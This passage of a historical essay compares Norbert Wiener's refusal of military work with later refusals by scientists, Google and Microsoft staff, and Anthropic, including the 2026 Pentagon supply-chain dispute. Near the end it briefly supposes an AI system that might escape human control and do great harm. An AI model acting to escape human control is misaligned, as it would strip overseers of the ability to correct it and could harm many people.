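A refusal might protect people indirectly if other scientists followed the example. Few of Wiener's colleagues seem to have wanted to. The historian Steve Heims spent several years asking mathematicians and scientists what they thought of Wiener's social concerns. Technology and Society quotes the typical answer, that Wiener was a great mathematician "but he was also an eccentric".

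Wiener had more success with the public. Dyson writes that the letter immediately made him as famous at 52 as he had been as a child prodigy, and Wiener used that fame to warn people about automation. Gaining this audience may well be the most useful thing the refusal achieved, although *Cybernetics* would have found him readers anyway. An unknown engineer who turned down the same request would probably not have received such attention.

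However, people who leave a project can no longer argue inside it. That matters only if they would have argued for restraint and somebody would have listened. Von Neumann stayed close to the military, and in 1954 he chaired a committee that urged the Air Force to build intercontinental missiles faster. Oppenheimer also stayed, and in October 1949 he and his fellow advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, recommended against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead three months later. Wiener had much less standing in Washington than Oppenheimer, so he probably gave up little influence over weapons by staying away.

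### Refusing together

Wiener told other scientists about his decision but did not organise them. Victor Paschkis, an engineer at Columbia University, tried to do so in 1949 by forming the Society for Social Responsibility in Science, at the urging of the pacifist leader A. J. Muste. Its members refused work they considered "destructive" and urged their colleagues to give up all research that might contribute to war. Einstein joined in the summer of 1950, and *Science* printed his statement for the society that December, according to the bookseller Lynge's description of an offprint.

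Moore explains in *Disrupting Science* (2007) that the society rarely acted as a group. Its members, some of them Quakers, believed that change would come through individual consciences, so they supported one another, discussed their responsibilities and hoped that others would reconsider too. Members scattered across universities and companies can all refuse without leaving any one weapons project short of staff. To lower *r*, enough people with the same skill have to refuse the same work at about the same time, as Google employees tried to do in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI. Moore found that the society never became more than a forum for discussion and lost visibility as other groups took bolder steps. She doesn't credit it with stopping or delaying a weapon.

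Refusing military work also put scientists' careers at risk. Federal funding for scientific research and education rose from $50 million in 1939 to nearly $15 billion in 1970, and between 1947 and 1960 most of the federal money for science came from the Defense Department. *Arms and the Man*, a Cold War essay in the magazine *Dissent*, argued that if many scientists refused military work, they would have to leave science altogether, because the military paid for most of the jobs, directly or indirectly. They could also expect trouble from the government. Moore cites the historian Jessica Wang's finding that scientists made up more than half of the people the federal government investigated between 1947 and 1954.

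A mass refusal might still have succeeded. The armed forces paid for so much science because they needed it, and they could not have replaced thousands of physicists quickly. But each physicist would have had to risk his career before he knew whether the others would join him, and the military funding increased that risk.

Scientists acted together on 4 March 1969, during the Vietnam War, when researchers at MIT and other universities stopped work for a day to protest against the misuse of science. The New York branch of a new radical scientists' group made joining the stoppage its first action, according to AIP's magazine *Physics Today*. One day was too short to delay a weapon, but protests at MIT continued. Many were about the university's Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for the Navy's submarine-launched missiles. The protests led MIT to give up the laboratory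 in 1973, but it stayed in Cambridge as an independent non-profit company and went on designing missile guidance.

### "Their Russian counterparts"

On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. Less than three weeks later the Harvard geologist Kirtley Mather said that some American scientists had taken an informal vow not to do research whose basic purpose was destruction. Mather (1950) thought the vow would achieve nothing while "their Russian counterparts" were preparing to wipe out the United States.

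This objection differs from replaceability because a Soviet physicist would build the bomb for the other side, not fill an empty desk at Los Alamos. Even if every American scientist refused and nobody replaced them, Stalin might then be the only leader with hydrogen bombs. The formula can't settle whether that would be worse, because *H* counts only the harm from the project the scientist refuses to join.

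Wiener agreed with a good deal of this. He had never taken seriously administrators' claims that a rival would need many years to copy the atomic bomb, and he wrote that Americans in the Soviet position would have had to do exactly what the Soviets did, including spying. But he thought the American bomb had helped to drive the Soviet effort, so he believed that building more American bombs would not solve the problem. Until the Korean War began in June 1950, he wrote articles opposing the arms race and the hydrogen bomb and supporting international agreement on atomic energy. Triclot includes "A Rebellious Scientist after Two Years" (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 1948) among these articles.

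An agreement would meet Mather's objection because both sides would have to stop. Scientists on one side can't force the other to stop by refusing, though they might hope it would follow their example. But Andrei Sakharov, who had worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb since 1948 and helped design it, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

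Mather also gave rare evidence that refusals were affecting a weapons programme. He said the Atomic Energy Commission found it "extremely difficult" to recruit scientists for the hydrogen bomb, that quite a few were staying in their jobs, and that universities were not taking on the work. Some scientists had helped with the atomic bomb only because Germany might build one first, and they did not feel the same urgency about the Soviet Union.

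He gave no figures, and not everyone who stayed away was refusing on principle. In early 1950 nobody knew how to make a working hydrogen bomb, which was a good reason not to move to New Mexico to work on one. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a practical design about a year later, and the United States tested a bomb based on it in November 1952. The difficulty in recruiting may have delayed the programme by some months, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the unsolved physics.

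Hans Bethe was one of the scientists who at first refused. He changed his mind after the Korean War broke out, reasoning that somebody else would do the work if he didn't and that at Los Alamos he might still be a force for disarmament. Years later he said that this argument had seemed quite logical, but that he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist.

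## Refusals by AI researchers and companies

Engineers still read Wiener's letter, but those who cite it seldom use it as a reason to refuse anything. *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017), an essay in a special issue of Technology and Society dedicated to Wiener, quotes the letter at length and treats his readiness to speak out as "a model for activism and ethical engagement". Near the end, it criticizes Facebook, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon for setting up a joint body on AI ethics whose workings outsiders could not see. It asks for more transparency but does not ask anyone to stop work.

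Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, included Wiener's letter in his course materials. He labelled it only with the author, magazine and year, so it is hard to know what he wanted students to conclude from it. In his lecture *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, Rogaway (2015) argued that scientists should decide for themselves which work they will do, but he thought very few did. He pointed out that American companies never had trouble finding the hundreds of thousands of scientists and engineers they needed to build weapons, which strongly supports the replaceability argument.

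Other writers on AI cite Wiener for different reasons. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* and *The history of digital ethics* (2025) present him as someone who warned very early about intelligent machines. Cao (2025), in *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate*, discusses the letter as history, though Cao describes Wiener's work on guns as missile science. Cao traces a chatbot's prediction of the next word back to Wiener's wartime report on prediction, probably the paper he withheld. The connection is loose, because language models learn from huge amounts of text by quite different methods. Even if there is a connection, Wiener could hardly have guessed in 1947 that he should worry about this use of his mathematics.

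The academics who supported Google's staff in 2018 did not mention Wiener in their open letter, nor did Anthropic's chief executive mention him in 2026. The comparisons with Wiener below are an outsider's and don't show that he influenced anyone.

The AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers came closest to repeating what Wiener did. In the late 1970s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded his postdoctoral post. According to Swarthmore magazine, he then realised that his only likely sponsors wanted the technology for cruise missiles, and he resolved never to take military money again. He accepts that some military-funded research is virtuous, but he said that taking the money would blur his message. Trinity News quotes him as saying, "A testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful." Kuipers worked on representing common-sense knowledge, a subject with plenty of civilian projects, and later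 supervised 37 doctoral students.

In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) also urge AI researchers to avoid military funding, but a young researcher might find that harder now. The paper reports that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023, when it made up 95% of the federal total. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia go further than Wiener did, advising researchers who can't avoid the money to consider ways to "sabotage" military agendas through collective action.

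### Project Maven

Google was helping the Pentagon build software that picks out objects in drone video. In April 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never "build warfare technology". They added, in a passage reprinted in Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*, that they could not leave the moral responsibility for their work to anyone else. Wiener had reached much the same conclusion about his ideas. About a dozen employees resigned.

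Google replied that its software only recognised images. ICRAC, a committee of academics who campaign against robotic weapons, organised the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, which attracted 1,179 signatures. The signatories feared that once commanders trusted the software to label objects, they would be tempted to let it choose targets. Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military* adds that a company helping with a harmless military problem can't ensure that nobody will later adapt the program for killing. The same dual-use problem favours a general refusal here, because a company that permits harmless uses has to know what its customer is doing.

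The staff won most of what they wanted. In June 2018 Google published AI principles. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that they ruled out many kinds of weapons and surveillance. That October Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit those principles. It let the Maven contract expire in March 2019. Machine-learning researchers surveyed for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) broadly supported this withdrawal.

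The Pentagon still got its software, because the data-analysis company Palantir took over. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that Google's contract was worth a few million dollars and that Palantir's Maven business since then has been worth $13 billion. When Microsoft was bidding for JEDI, its employees wrote in a letter, reprinted in Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, that if another company would do the work instead, they would ask its workers to refuse too. They were right that stopping the work would require refusals at other companies, but Microsoft kept bidding and in 2019 won the contract, which the Pentagon later cancelled.

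In February 2025, less than seven years after making its promise, Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership".

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei refused on 26 February.

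Dario Amodei of Anthropic refused very little by Wiener's standards. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The armed forces and intelligence agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and he wanted this to continue. He would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

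Amodei made the two exceptions for different reasons. He thought mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democracy. Officials can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current AI was too unreliable, and he said they might eventually prove critical to national defence. He offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable, whereas Wiener had refused to share his work with a missile researcher.

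Amodei also argued for arming democracies, because he believes the United States and its allies need AI to defeat their "autocratic adversaries". He described the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine as vital. His argument resembles Mather's objection about the Soviet Union, that if only the more scrupulous side refuses, the other side gains an advantage. This is a strong argument against a general refusal, at least for people who expect democracies to use the weapons better. It gives much less support to spying on Americans, since a Chinese military programme is no reason to do that. The exception for autonomous weapons is more vulnerable to the argument, because a rival might be willing to field unreliable ones first.

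The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was illegal. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Slashdot, *Anthropic CEO Says AI Company 'Cannot In Good Conscience Accede' To Pentagon*, 2026). On this view, elected politicians make the law, officers follow it, and a supplier should not add rules of its own. Somebody also has to decide whether a particular search counts as mass surveillance, and a commander can't wait for a company's lawyers to consider the question.

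These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but weaker reasons for punishing Anthropic. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere and offered to help it switch. A requirement that uses be "lawful" also protects people only as well as the law does, and Amodei argued that the law had not kept up.

*Selective Virtue* (2026), a Small Wars Journal article by a retired Army officer, called Anthropic's whole position contradictory because Amodei predicts that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs while his company keeps building it. Wiener was open to a similar charge because he feared automatic factories but kept publishing on cybernetics. But inconsistency about jobs does not make someone wrong about surveillance.

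On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Because the government had relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that using Claude posed a national-security risk.

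On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood when he wrote on 20 November.

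Wiener gave up money and influence over computing, but the government did not retaliate against him for the letter. If the ruling stands, other companies will know that even a limited refusal can lead to an official penalty.

### Google's staff try again

While Anthropic was holding out, about 800 employees of Google and 100 of OpenAI signed an open letter supporting it, called "We Will Not Be Divided" (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that he would push for the same two limits, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026). Yet OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the decision to blacklist Anthropic. It said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the terms allowed "all lawful use". At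 least one senior employee resigned, and Altman later apologised for the deal, admitting that it looked "sloppy and opportunistic".

Google was also negotiating. On 27 April more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. The Pentagon's classified networks are cut off from the internet, so Google would not be able to see how its Gemini models were used there. The employees argued that any limits would therefore depend on trusting the Pentagon.

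The Google employees' argument is closer to Wiener's reasoning than Anthropic's position is. Like Wiener, they did not want to rely on the people who would control the technology, and they saw secrecy as part of the problem. A Gemini engineer who can't find out how the military is using the model can't take responsibility for that use. But their request was narrower than a general refusal, because it left Google free to do unclassified military work.

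The deal became public the same week. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported that the number of signatures later reached about 1,000 but management did not give way. The contract allows the AI to be used for "any lawful" purpose. It states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. The contract also requires Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

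Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent this. He says he reasoned that Google wouldn't care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit, because AI companies depend on a few stars who are very hard to replace. So he concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean. He also wrote 25 pages of proposed terms that would have required human control over targeting and banned untargeted profiling, but left Google free to help with missile defence and logistics.

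Dean publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Google took the Pentagon deal and Dean stayed. Turner infers that Dean never threatened to leave, which may be right, but Turner could not know what Dean had said in private. Turner then resigned without another job lined up. He could withhold only his future work, since Google kept the work he had already done, much as the government already had Wiener's paper.

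The main differences from Wiener's refusal are these:

| Case | Who refused | What they refused | Past or future work | Trust in the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1947 | One person | Military help in general | Both | Very little |
| Kuipers, late 1970s | One person | All military funding | Future | Not his main reason |
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 staff | All "warfare technology" | A current contract and future work | Too little to leave the moral decisions to the user |
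| Anthropic, 2026 | A company | Two uses | Current and future service | Enough for most military work |
| Google letter, April 2026 | About 1,000 staff | All classified work | Future | Little, since Google could not check |
| Turner, 2026 | One person | Two uses, then his job | Future | Little without binding terms |

### Why the staff had less leverage in 2026

Google risked little by giving way over Project Maven in 2018. The contract was small, and nobody had threatened to punish the company for leaving it. By 2026 the Pentagon was requesting $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare in a single budget, and it had just blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted terms similar to Google's, so Google could say it was only doing what its competitors did. Google had also removed the promise that its employees could have held it to.

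The staff also had less power. The Maven signatures represented nearly 5% of the roughly 85,000 people employed by Google's parent company, Alphabet, in spring 2018. By 2025 Alphabet had more than 180,000 employees, and 1,000 signatures represented only about 0.5% of them. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened the employees' position and that companies now hoped AI might replace engineers. She also said that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made organising harder. One DeepMind researcher told *Fortune* that many colleagues didn't know about the deal.

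How much the company stood to lose probably mattered more than the number of signatures. Since 2018, companies have still given way when they had less to lose. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia credit a campaign by Microsoft workers with helping to make the company reduce its ties with the Israeli military. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms, according to Bloomberg.

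Google's withdrawal from Maven in 2018 also had a longer effect than Palantir's takeover suggests. The *New York Times* reported in March 2026 that it still made some Pentagon officials reluctant to rely on Google, and that the employees' support for Anthropic in court had added to their doubts. These doubts may have delayed the deal by a few weeks.

### Leaving because of AI itself

Some researchers have left their jobs because they think AI is dangerous no matter who uses it. NYU Stern's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* compares worried AI researchers with the scientists of the Manhattan Project, who saw the risks early but felt powerless to impose limits. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, resigned from Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He did not accuse Google of behaving badly. He told the *New York Times* that part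 of him regretted his life's work and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that "if I hadn't done it, somebody else would have".

Wiener's reasoning in the letter applies only partly to Hinton. Both men believed that scientists share responsibility for what others do with the knowledge they supply. But Wiener was choosing whom to tell, because he distrusted the people who would use his work. An AI system that might escape human control could do terrible harm even in the hands of well-meaning people, so keeping it from militarists would not be enough. Wiener did worry about this in the 1949 essay that Freethink describes, where he predicted that machines would do what people asked even when people should have asked for something else. Hinton's most important ideas had been in print for decades and he could not take them back, so his resignation looks more like Wiener's later turn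 to publicity than like the letter.

Daniel Kokotajlo's reasons were closer to those in Wiener's letter. He left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Wiener had also rejected any censorship he had no part in, but he had much less to lose. Journalists reported on the agreements in May 2024, and OpenAI dropped them and let former employees keep their shares.
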